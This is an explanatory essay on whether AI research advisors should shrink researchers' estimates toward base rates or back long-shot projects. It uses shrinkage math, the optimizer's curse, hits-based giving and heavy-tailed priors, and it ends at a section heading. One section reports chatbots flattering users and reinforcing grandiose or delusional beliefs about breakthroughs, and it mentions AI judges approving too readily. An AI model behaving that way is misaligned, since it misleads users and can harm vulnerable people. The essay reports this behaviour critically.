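# Should AI research advisors discourage long-shot projects by shrinking toward base rates?

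## Base rates, shrinkage and long shots explained

An AI research advisor is an AI system that a researcher asks to judge, rank or improve a project before doing the work. Researchers already use general AI tools this way. The Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) reports a June 2024 survey of 6,215 researchers at two German organisations. Testing ideas was among their most common uses of AI, along with writing code and drafting papers. Early in 2026, 81% of the 1,260 social scientists in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) had used AI in their research, and advice on methods was among the most common uses after coding and editing. These social scientists had signed up for a study that offered access to Anthropic's own model, so they are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

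Some companies also build systems for this purpose. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) is a group of AI agents that work together to generate hypotheses and rank them in an "idea tournament", comparing two at a time through simulated scientific debates. In May 2026 the company announced it would open the system to individual researchers, who remain responsible for any decisions they make with it.

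Most new ideas in science fail, and the people who propose them tend to be optimistic about them. An advisor that adjusts their estimates toward the usual success rate will therefore be more accurate on average, but it may also steer them away from the few projects that produce most of the value. Whether an advisor should make this correction depends partly on the evidence and partly on the purpose of the advice.

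### Probability, worth and recommendation

Suppose a biologist asks an advisor whether to spend the next two years on an idea that most of her colleagues expect to fail. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of decision a "first gate", since good judgment here can save months of labour and a great deal of computing. They study a narrower question, which is whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is true. The advisor's answer can contain a probability that the project will succeed, an estimate of what success would be worth, and a recommendation. It is easy to mix these up. For example, "This will probably not work, so look for something else" moves from a probability to a recommendation without considering what success would be worth.

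Human reviewers may do the same. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, the economists Franzoni and Stephan (2021) suggest that funding panels try to guard against an "empty basket" by looking for reasons why a project will yield nothing and paying less attention to its value if it succeeds. To counter this, Franzoni and Stephan have reviewers assess separately what the project could find, how likely the method is to work, how likely the sought result is if the method works, what else the attempt might produce, and how much each finding would be worth.

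Their main illustration is IceCube, a detector at the South Pole that looks for neutrinos, nearly massless particles that reach Earth from distant parts of the universe. When the physicist Francis Halzen proposed the idea in 1987, the method was uncertain because nobody knew how deep the ice had to be before it was free of bubbles, and the early estimate was wrong by about a kilometre. There was also uncertainty about nature, since even a perfect detector would see nothing unless the right cosmic events took place. The value of a detection was a separate uncertainty, and so were the by-products. The sensors the team had placed in ice that was too shallow turned out to make an extremely sensitive detector of exploding stars.

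A project's value can also differ between society and the scientist in charge. Franzoni and Stephan argue that the value of a finding to science and society cannot fall below zero, although the work still takes money and time. The value to the scientist can be negative, because a failed project may damage their reputation or a grant application, and researchers without tenure have more to lose. So two people could agree on a project's odds and its value to science and still have good reasons to choose differently.

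People who evaluate AI-generated research ideas make a similar distinction. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, separates novelty (how an idea differs from existing work), feasibility (whether anyone could carry out its steps) and value (how important the contribution would be). One benchmark it covers, AI Idea Bench, blurs these categories by scoring feasibility partly on how often other scientists have cited the papers related to each step of an idea. A widely cited method may still be useless for the step at hand.

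### The basic terms

A **base rate** is the share of similar past projects that succeeded. Drug development has unusually good data on this. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate that a candidate drug starting laboratory and animal testing has an 8.5% chance of approval. They multiply the chances of passing each stage: 68% of candidates go on to human trials, 60.2% of those pass the first phase, 35.9% of those pass the second, 65.5% of those pass the third, and regulators approve 88.3% of the remainder. For a drug starting its first human trial, the same figures give a chance of about 12.5%.

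The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Of 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had entered some kind of human study, 40% had entered a randomised trial and 5% had won approval, according to *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*. The rate also varies by period. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected six decades of published figures and found that about 80% to 91% of drugs entering human trials failed, with the worst results in the 2000s and 2010s. Several of these authors belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, which they blame for many of the failures, though low success rates in drug development are not in dispute.

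The **reference class** is the set of past projects that someone counts as similar when working out a base rate. Sertkaya and colleagues report that 4.1% of cancer drugs reach approval, compared with 15.5% of drugs for infections and 17.8% of drugs for blood disorders. A researcher with an idea for treating leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, could argue for using either the lowest or the highest of these rates. According to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, 36% of the repeat experiments in a large psychology project found a significant effect in the same direction as the original, compared with 61% in an experimental economics project that covered only 18 studies. Someone who wants to build on a published experiment about how people handle money could use either figure. Much of science has no good base rate because, as Franzoni and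 Stephan point out, many failed projects are never published.

**Shrinkage**, a standard tool in statistics, means moving an estimate for one project toward the average of its reference class, and further when the evidence about that project is weaker. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) studied 23,747 clinical trial results in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* and calculated that a result that only just reaches statistical significance overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. If such a trial reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 17 points, a better guess is 10.

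The overstatement comes from selection. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe how internet companies test thousands of small product changes on their users. The changes that score best include both good ideas and ideas that got lucky in the test, so on average they do less well afterwards. A researcher selects her favourite idea in a similar way, picking it from among many because it looks promising to her. Optimism adds to the overstatement. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the leaders of 740 trials for the probability that their own trial would produce a positive result, recruit enough patients and finish on time. Their forecasts were too optimistic, but only about one in six of the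 people invited took part, so the size of the bias among all trial leaders is less certain.

**Calibration** means that things given a probability of 10%, for example, happen about 10% of the time. **Discrimination** is the ability to score better projects higher than worse ones. A forecaster can have either without the other. An advisor that gave every candidate drug an 8.5% chance of approval would be well calibrated over thousands of drugs but useless for choosing between any two of them. Using separate rates for cancer, infections and blood disorders would keep it calibrated and improve its discrimination a little, but it could not tell a good cancer drug from a bad one. *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction, describes the opposite fault, which is also common, in models that rank patients well but overestimate every patient's risk. An advisor with that fault could tell the biologist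 which of her ideas was best but badly mislead her about whether even that one was likely to work.

**Expected value** is the sum of all possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a new telescope has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 40% chance that the event it is designed to detect will occur. The chance of a detection is then 20%. If a detection is worth 80 points and anything else is worth nothing, the expected value is 16 points. Franzoni and Stephan combine their reviewers' answers in this way, then add the expected value of each by-product, calculated similarly.

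A distribution is **heavy-tailed** when a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. A research field would be heavy-tailed if one paper in a hundred attracted half of the later work. Azevedo and colleagues report heavy tails at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where outlier ideas brought a large share of the gains from product changes. When tails are heavy, the most extreme results need the least shrinkage.

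A **long shot** is a project that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. Franzoni and Stephan give the example of ipilimumab, a cancer drug that releases a brake on the immune system. While James Allison was pursuing it, cancer vaccines were showing very little effect, several related antibodies had caused serious harm, and pharmaceutical companies had no interest. The drug was approved in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. An advisor that looked only at the record of similar treatments would have given him poor odds, and may well have been right. We can't tell from one success, chosen in hindsight, how many equally unpromising projects failed.

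### A worked example

The biologist has a safe project and a long shot, and each would take two years. A solid, ordinary result counts as a payoff of 1. The safe project has a 60% chance of that payoff, so its expected value is 0.6. She gives the long shot a 20% chance of a payoff of 40, so its expected value by her estimate is 0.2 × 40, or 8.

The advisor compares her idea with similar past attempts and shrinks her 20% to 3%. This severe correction cuts the long shot's expected value from 8 to 1.2, which is still twice that of the safe project. The advisor would have to halve its estimate to 1.5% for the two projects to have equal expected value.

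At a 3% chance of success, the long shot is worth less than the safe project if its payoff is below 20, because 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, the safe project's expected value. At her original estimate of 20%, the break-even payoff would have been only 3.

| Payoff of the long shot | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 3% | Better choice after shrinkage (safe project = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.06 | Safe project, as before |
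| 10 | 2 | 0.3 | Safe project; the long shot was ahead before |
| 20 | 4 | 0.6 | Equal; the long shot was ahead before |
| 40 | 8 | 1.2 | Long shot, as before |

Shrinking a probability does not by itself count against a project. In this example, it changes the ranking only when the payoff lies between 3 and 20. Below that range the safe project is better with or without the correction, and above it the long shot is. If an advisor reports only the 3%, the biologist has an accurate number but cannot tell which of these cases she is in.

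The payoff estimate deserves as much suspicion as the probability, because the figure of 40 came from the same hopeful person. If the true figure is 20, the long shot loses its whole advantage. By-products, however, can raise the long shot's value. If the payoff is only 10 but a failed attempt would still leave behind a dataset worth 0.4, the expected value is 0.03 × 10 plus 0.97 × 0.4, or about 0.69, which puts the long shot slightly ahead of the safe project again.

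Expected value also leaves out how each choice would feel to the person making it. The long shot gives the biologist a 97% chance of missing her main goal, compared with 40% for the safe project. If she needs a result to keep her job, she may reasonably prefer the safe one. A funder can see the choice differently because it pays for a **portfolio**, a set of projects judged by its combined result. If it backs thirty such long shots, and their chances are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds.

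People can accept the 3% and still disagree about what the advisor should do with it. Some think it should tell researchers the base rate and correct their hopes, even if many of them then drop the idea. Others think it should encourage long shots wherever a few successes bring most of the value. Still others think it should set out the odds and payoffs and let the researcher decide. There is also a case for judging the advice by its effect on a whole field. Thousands of researchers may consult the same few systems, so advice that is sensible for each of them could lead to **homogenisation**, a narrowing of the range of questions and methods the community pursues.

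## The case for telling researchers the base rate

A hopeful estimate mixes information about the project with error. An advisor that knows roughly how large the error tends to be can do better by correcting the estimate than by accepting or ignoring it. In the simplest case, an exact rule gives the size of the correction.

### How far to shrink

Suppose the true values of the projects in a reference class vary around an average, the **prior mean**. Their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from that average, is the prior spread. A researcher can't see the true value of her own project. She has an estimate, which is the true value plus an error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and the standard deviation of these errors is the noise spread. An advisor could correct her estimate like this:

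corrected estimate = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)

If *w* is 1, the advisor takes her estimate literally. If *w* is 0, it ignores her and reports the average. Anywhere in between it makes two kinds of mistake, because it understates the real differences between projects by the fraction 1 − *w* and lets through the fraction *w* of the noise. Its average squared error is

(1 − *w*)² × prior variance + *w*² × noise variance

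where a variance is the square of a spread. Differentiating with respect to *w* and setting the result to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

*w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

When true values and errors both follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives the same formula, and no other correction has a smaller average squared error.

A value of 1 again means a solid, ordinary result. Suppose projects like the biologist's have a prior mean of 1 and a prior spread of 1, her estimates have a noise spread of 2, and she rates her favourite idea at 9. Then *w* = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the corrected value is 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6.

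With this correction, the average squared error over many such projects is 0.8. Taking her estimates literally would give 4, and reporting the average for every project would give 1. Her raw estimates are therefore less accurate than the average alone, but the advisor can still improve on the average by using her corrected estimates.

The answer is very sensitive to the noise:

| Noise spread | Weight *w* | Corrected value of an estimate of 9 |
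|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.5 |

Shrinking toward the base rate also raises estimates that fall below it. If a nervous student thinks her idea is worth nothing, and her estimates are as noisy as the biologist's, the advisor should tell her it is worth 0.8.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors that cancel out over many projects don't cancel when a researcher picks the project with the highest estimate, because that estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. If 20 projects are equally valuable and each has an unbiased estimate, the project with the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, that error averages about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, compared with 0.85 for three projects.

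If all 20 projects are worth 1 and the noise spread is 2, the favourite will look worth about 4.7. Real projects differ in value. With the biologist's prior spread of 1, the best-looking of 20 ideas would have an average estimate of about 5.2 and an average true value of about 1.8. Applying the weight of 0.2 to an estimate of 5.2 also gives 1.8, so the rule for correcting a single estimate also removes the curse, if the advisor has both spreads right.

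The biologist should still choose that idea, since 1.8 is better than the average of 1. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the optimizer may be making good decisions and still expect too much from them. Having a clear winner reduces the overestimate less than one might expect. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values were one standard deviation of the noise apart. An analyst would pick the best option 73% of the time but would still overrate the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average. They had originally put the average overestimate at 0.22.

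The curse does lead to bad choices when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them well studied and half speculative. True values had a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars in both groups, but the noise in the estimates had a spread of 50 for the well-studied charities and 200 for the speculative ones. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93% of the time, and the pick was usually wrong. A donor who ignored the speculative group would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the best-looking charity in it. The formula gives estimates a weight of 0.8 for well-studied charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. Using those weights meant picking a well-studied charity 90% of the time, and the pick was right in about three cases out of four.

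A long shot usually resembles the speculative charities, because less is known about it. An advisor that compares it with a safe project on raw estimates will tend to favour the one the researcher understands less well. But titotal assumed that true value varied equally in both groups, and the formula depends only on the ratio of the spread in estimation error to the spread in true value. If speculative projects also had four times the spread in true value, their estimates would deserve the same weight as the others. Whether long shots in science vary that much is an empirical question.

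Shrinkage has also worked outside simulations. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) tested a version of it on real experiments at Meta, where it reduced bias more than existing methods did. The simulations and real data together showed that the method still worked well when its statistical assumptions were substantially wrong. Meta is an unusually favourable setting, though, because it runs many experiments and can learn the two spreads from its own records.

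### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same reasoning to donors in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011). He criticised a common line of thought in which a donor makes a rough estimate of how much good a programme does and treats it as the expected value, because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. The donor then allows a margin for caution by reasoning that even if the programme has a 75% chance of failing, a quarter of the estimated value is still excellent.

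Karnofsky thought this went wrong at the second step, because an estimate can be unbiased and still be a poor guide to the expected value. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate built that preference into a formula, scoring each beer as if it had received ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

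Karnofsky proposed the normal model described above for judging charities, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. The most striking result is that a donor should expect less from a very large claim than from a modest one if the noise in each claim is as large as the claim itself. Suppose the donor's past actions have had values with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and somebody claims that a new action has a value of *X*, with a noise spread that is also *X*. The weight is then 1 ÷ (1 + *X*²), and the corrected value is *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²). A claim of 1 comes down to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

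This explains why Karnofsky distrusted round-number discounts. A donor who takes 99% off the claim of 100 feels very cautious but is left with 1, which is still a hundred times too high. The biologist's payoff of 40 may be similarly inflated. If she arrived at it by multiplying several guesses together, an advisor should shrink it as well as her probability of success.

Karnofsky also worried that if donors take estimates literally, a charity gains by announcing a huge figure and disclosing little about how it got there, and nobody has much reason to pay for a sceptical investigation. A researcher seeking a grant could exaggerate in the same way. Shrinkage instead rewards better evidence, because less noisy estimates get more weight. The average of four independent assessments has half the noise spread of one, so if four experts who had not conferred all put the biologist's idea at 9, the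 corrected value would rise from 2.6 to 5. An advisor can therefore tell her what would change its answer, such as a pilot experiment or an outside opinion.

The result about very large claims assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim, which suits wild guesses better than careful estimates. It also assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, in which giant successes almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed field, the largest estimates should be shrunk less. A reader who replied to the GiveWell post raised a related worry about its charts, which combined a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10. The reader thought the two were so far apart that one of them had to be wrong, and that averaging them avoided the problem.

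The biologist's case has a milder version of the same problem. Under the advisor's assumptions, an estimate of 9 or more should occur about once in 6,000 projects. If the advisor sees such estimates every week, then either researchers' estimates are noisier than it assumed, they are generally too high, or the projects vary more than it assumed. It should shrink estimates more in the first two cases and less in the third.

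### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

The case for telling researchers the base rate is strongest when they have already received a lot of encouragement. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his forties, began to think he might be a mathematical genius who could change the world. *AI幻觉最可怕的人类副作用出现了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, presents him as a genius made by AI and suggests that a month later he would not have known whether to laugh or cry. Chatbots can feed such beliefs by affirming grandiose ideas, as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes. An analysis covered in Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Because these users were already delusional, the analysis can't show how often chatbots mislead ordinary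 scientists.

A chatbot's praise for a supposed breakthrough should count for little, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one in a thousand people who believe they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot is right, and that the chatbot praises every real breakthrough and 80% of the mistaken ones. Its praise raises the chance that a breakthrough is real from 0.1% to about 0.125%. Passing a strict test that 90% of real breakthroughs and 5% of mistaken ones pass would then raise it to about 2%. Asking the same chatbot again adds almost no evidence, because its second answer shares the errors of the first.

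An online guide written for people in this position, last revised around September 2025, follows much the same logic. Its author warns that far more people have fooled themselves in this way than have made a real breakthrough, and then proposes three checks:

1. Give a written summary to a different, leading AI model, with memory and personalisation switched off, and do not present the work as your own. Decide how much weight its answer deserves before reading it. If the answer is critical, do not take it back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.
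2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis that could prove false. Register the prediction publicly, then run the experiment.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version you can, link to the evidence and ask other people for criticism.

Deciding on the weight *w* before seeing the estimate leaves less temptation to adjust it. The first check, however, is only as good as the model that performs it. When one reader tried it on an old essay about ageing and cancer, Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay highly, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty. Those models are now well out of date, and researchers have since measured the tendency of AI judges to approve too much.

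Other readers thought the guide would discourage valid work. One pointed out that much good science fails the second check as written, including building instruments, making observations without a hypothesis, and finding a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. Someone with an idea of that kind might see the guide's standard as a way to win an argument. Another reader had been developing a theory with an AI model's help when the guide appeared. The project matched the list of warning signs uncomfortably well, and the reader felt humiliated and carried on with a constant sense of dread. None of the experts the reader wrote to had replied, so the reader decided to write something up for peer review, where experts would have to assess it.

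The guide's author accepted much of this but kept the strict wording, because the people who most needed a check would assume that they were the exception if told that a hypothesis is sometimes unnecessary. The author was horrified by the thought of discouraging a future Feynman, but the typical submission had much more basic faults, such as adding quantities measured in different units. The author also asked how to reassure people with sound work without giving everyone else an excuse.

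Much of the disagreement comes from treating a low base rate as an instruction to stop. The guide recommends a one-hour test before another six months of work, and a person with a real breakthrough loses very little by running it. The reader who lived with dread had a different problem, because the later checks depended on experts who never answered. An advisor that gives the base rate should therefore suggest a next test that the person can carry out. It should also apply this reference class only to people who belong in it. A trained biologist proposing an experiment in her own field has far better odds than an amateur with a theory of everything, and a rate that was reasonable in 2025 may already be too low.

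### The prior as a guess

The argument so far assumes that the advisor knows the prior mean and the two spreads, but in most of science these will be guesses. A former GiveWell analyst makes this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. A wrong-way reduction, a term from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has. The analyst accepts that Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with long records of its estimates and their outcomes. Elsewhere, people have to make up the prior. Someone asked for the chance that some revolutionary technology will arrive may say one in 10,000, then one in 100, then settle on one in 1,000 as a compromise. Putting such a number into a formula makes it look much better founded than it is.

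In the biologist's example, the result can depend heavily on the guess. If the true values of projects like hers have a spread of 4 instead of 1, the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and her estimate of 9 falls only to 7.4. The advisor might have no data to distinguish the two cases, because it sees estimates but seldom learns true values. The advisor also has to choose a reference class. Karnofsky said he did not know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. He also recalled that BeerAdvocate once used more than ten imaginary reviews, and that when it reduced the number, little-known beers with high ratings overtook mainstream ones at the top of its list.

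His own solution was to rely on intuition and say so, since a formula that leaves out most of what he knows could be less accurate. The former analyst replied that this is ordinary good judgment, and that calling it a Bayesian adjustment suggests a mathematical method for critical thinking that does not exist. A correction can also count the same doubt twice. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the estimate rests almost entirely on a single experiment, and titotal thinks that also applying a full correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake. The biologist may likewise have lowered her own hopes before consulting the advisor.

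The best reply is that nobody can avoid the guess. Taking an estimate literally means setting *w* to 1, which is correct only if the estimate has no noise or the prior is infinitely wide. An infinitely wide prior makes a project worth a million ordinary results as plausible as a project worth one, which no scientist believes. An advisor that declines to shrink has therefore also chosen a prior, and a bad one. The former analyst suggested looking at a problem through several models, favouring work that gives early feedback and learning more about the subject. This is good advice, and an advisor that shrinks can follow all of it, since each suggestion is a way to reduce noise or check the prior.

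A rough prior can also be quite badly wrong and still help. Suppose the noise spread is still 2, and the advisor uses a weight of 0.2 because it assumes the prior spread is 1. Its corrected estimates will have a smaller average squared error than the raw ones as long as the true spread is below about 2.4. If the spread is right but the prior mean is wrong, the corrected estimates are still more accurate unless the mean is off by more than about 2.2, which is more than twice the value of an ordinary project. An advisor that is less sure of its prior can shrink less. A weight of 0.5 would improve on the raw estimates up to a true spread of about 3.5.

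Because the prior is uncertain, the advisor has a strong reason to explain how it adjusted the biologist's estimate. It could tell her that her estimate was 9, that comparison with one set of past projects lowers it to 2.6 and with another to 5, and that it is unclear which set fits her better. She could then point out what makes her project different, or mention that she had already allowed for optimism. If the advisor shrank her estimate without telling her, she could not challenge the adjustment. Even with a corrected forecast, she would still have to decide whether to pursue the project, and Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in the 1990s that people tend to be too bold in their forecasts and too timid in their choices.

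The tolerance for a wrong prior applies to the average over all projects, but the size of the error varies from project to project. Most projects are close to the prior mean and lose little from shrinkage. A project whose true value is 9 would receive a corrected estimate of 2.6 on average, so the advisor underestimates rare excellent projects by far more than it misjudges typical ones.

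## The case for backing long shots when a few successes bring most of the value

The harm from underestimating rare excellent projects depends on how much of the total value they bring. An advisor that undersells the best project in a hundred does a field little harm if that project is worth three ordinary ones, but if it is worth as much as the other 99 combined, that one mistake could outweigh everything the advisor gets right. People who think research is like the second case want an advisor to help scientists find promising long shots and to accept that most of them will fail.

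### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky set out the best-known version of this view in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he co-founded. He suspected that philanthropy was a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for a large share of the impact and make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failing, if the expected value was high enough. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), he imagined a philanthropist making ten big bets, of which nine fail and one succeeds so well that the ten together are still a good investment.

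Karnofsky considered a million-dollar grant certain to prevent 500 deaths exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. But he expected risky grants to come out ahead often, partly because of past successes in philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that these examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody knows how many failures lie behind each success. He replied that he was not picking winners from a huge pool, because each field had only a few prominent philanthropists. That reply is weaker for science, where millions of researchers have ideas and a historian can always find one that worked.

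In the essay, Karnofsky rejects several habits that are sensible elsewhere, including asking for strong evidence, looking for a high probability of success and deferring to experts. His test is whether a rule would systematically discourage the biggest hits imaginable. An advisor that told researchers to drop every idea with less than a 10% chance of success would clearly fail this test. A demand for strong evidence also fails, because gathering evidence costs money, and an idea that already has plenty of evidence has usually attracted other funders.

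Karnofsky still wanted funders to understand a field deeply, or to trust someone who did, before backing a project. He also wanted them to ask how much good it would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it was misguided. He was wary of ideas that look exciting to a casual observer but have no other backers, because the people who turned them down may have had good reasons. An AI research advisor could do some of this work by describing the best plausible outcome, making the case against the project and suggesting why other people had passed it over.

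The current statement from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is more cautious. *Hits-Based Giving* concedes that the organisation's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and gives this as a practical reason to sometimes favour a safer grant over a riskier one that looks better on paper. Staff forecast each grant's odds of success, track how the forecasts turn out, and do not fund a project if they can't tell what success would look like.

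One of Coefficient Giving's hits is a series of grants, starting in 2017, to David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker wanted to use machine learning to design proteins when the method was unproven, and he had trouble finding sustained funding. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The misses include work on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives, and many science grants that produced finished research without moving their field forward. Coefficient Giving offers these as examples, not as a full account of its spending, so they can't show whether the hits have been valuable enough to justify the money spent on the misses.

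### Karnofsky's two arguments

Karnofsky also wrote the 2011 case for shrinkage. He described his principles for finding hits as "very different" from those behind GiveWell, but the two arguments are easier to reconcile than this suggests. In 2011 he asked how far to believe an estimate, and in 2016 he asked how to act on one you believe. The philosopher Toby Ord drew this distinction in a comment on the GiveWell post. He thought few people would object to choosing the option with the highest expected value, and that Karnofsky was really objecting to using raw figures instead of correctly calculated ones. A donor who shrinks a 30% chance of success to 10%, and then funds the project because success would save 5,000 lives, follows both arguments.

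Amodei read the post as a broader practical objection. He thought expected value could be the right goal, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs was usually a poor way to pursue it because the calculation is too hard. This reading also fits the later essay, which relies on the judgment of people who know a field well and does not require a written justification for every grant.

Some tension remains, because in 2011 Karnofsky preferred strong evidence of good results to weak evidence of much better ones. Two considerations could justify the change. First, someone with deep knowledge of a field may make less noisy estimates than an outsider working from published evidence, so those estimates deserve more weight. Second, Ord argued that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for some of the most extreme cases. A prior with heavier tails would justify smaller corrections to very high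 estimates.

### Shrinkage under heavy tails

With a normal prior, an advisor keeps the same fraction of every estimate's distance from the average. If the fraction is 0.2, an estimate 8 above the average drops to 1.6 above it, and one 40 above drops to 8 above. This makes sense if true values that far out almost never occur, since an extreme estimate is then more likely to come from an error. In a heavy-tailed field, extreme values do occur occasionally. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an extreme estimate is then more likely to reflect a high true value than an error of that size.

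Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026), in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, prove a precise version of this. Let *d* be an estimate, equal to the true value plus normal noise with a spread of σ. Suppose that true values are spread symmetrically around zero and that, far from zero, their density falls in proportion to 1 ÷ |value|^(1 + β), where β is a positive number. A smaller β means a heavier tail. When *d* is large,

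corrected estimate ≈ *d* − σ²(1 + β) ÷ *d*

With these heavy tails, the amount subtracted approaches zero as the estimate grows, provided the tail falls smoothly and the noise stays the same size however large the estimate is. With a Laplace distribution, whose tails are lighter than these but heavier than a normal curve's, the correction levels off at a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller and smaller share of the estimate.

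The table applies two priors to the biologist's estimates, which have a noise spread of 2. One is the earlier normal prior, with a mean and spread both equal to 1. The other is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails (β = 1), with its centre and scale both equal to 1.

| Raw estimate | Corrected with the normal prior | Corrected with the Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
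| 9 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 21 | 5 | 20.6 |
| 41 | 9 | 40.8 |

The two priors give nearly the same estimate for an ordinary-looking project but very different estimates for an outstanding one. An advisor would find it hard to learn from experience which prior to use, because the two differ most in how often they produce extreme values, and a record of a few dozen projects may not contain any.

Correcting estimates with a prior of the wrong shape can make them less accurate. In one of Mudd's simulations, true effects came from distributions with increasingly heavy tails, while the analyst kept using a normal prior. When the tails were heaviest, the corrected estimates were less accurate than the raw ones. A hybrid method, which widens the prior for experiments with extreme results, was more accurate than the raw estimates however heavy the tails were.

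The real data were less alarming. Meta had run 167 experiments twice, so the second result could be used to check the first. The raw estimates had an average error of 1.280, which the normal prior reduced to 1.121 and the hybrid method to 1.012. The normal prior shrank the winners too much but was still better than no correction.

Meta can measure the noise in its experiments, but nobody can measure the noise in a scientist's estimate of how well her own idea will do. Such estimates are sometimes wrong by a factor of a hundred, so their errors may be heavy-tailed, as project values are, and Kulkarni and colleagues' result does not cover that case. Heavy-tailed project values are a good reason for an advisor to take a striking pilot experiment seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept a bold claim.

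An advisor can also allow for heavy tails and still be very sceptical. In *Good, Great, or Lucky?*, Polson and Scott (2012) searched the records of 53,038 listed companies in 93 countries for returns on assets that had stayed too high for too long to be luck. Their prior allowed for very large differences between companies, but also for a company's record being entirely due to chance. Their best estimate was that 262 companies, or 0.5%, had truly outperformed their peers over a sustained period.

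### Acting on a weak signal

Even an unreliable signal can be worth acting on when hits are valuable enough. Suppose 99% of projects in a field are worth 1 and the other 1%, the hits, are worth 100. The average project is worth 1.99, and the hits bring about half of the total value. An advisor notices something about the biologist's idea, such as an odd result in an early experiment, that is ten times as likely in a hit as in an ordinary project.

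Before the signal, the odds of a hit are 1 to 99. The signal multiplies them by ten, making them 10 to 99, a probability of about 9% (10 ÷ 109). The idea is still probably ordinary, but its expected value has risen from about 2 to about 10 (0.09 × 100 + 0.91 × 1).

An advisor that reported only the most likely outcome would give the biologist the same answer before and after the signal, and would be right 91% of the time. If she could instead choose a project worth a reliable 5, following that answer would halve her expected value. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the chance of a hit to about 50% and the expected value to about 51.

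The effect is also large across a whole field. Suppose there are 1,000 such projects, and the signal appears in half of the hits and 5% of the rest. About 55 projects would show the signal, including 5 hits. Those 55 would be worth about 550 in total, compared with an expected 110 or so for 55 projects chosen at random. About 50 of the 55 would still be ordinary, so an auditor who counted only successes might conclude that the advisor had no judgment.

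This argument depends on how valuable the hits are. If a hit were worth 10 instead of 100, the same signal would raise the expected value only from 1.1 to 1.8, and the project worth a reliable 5 would be a much better choice. These figures are invented, and whether hits in risky research are really so much more valuable than reliable results is an empirical question.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

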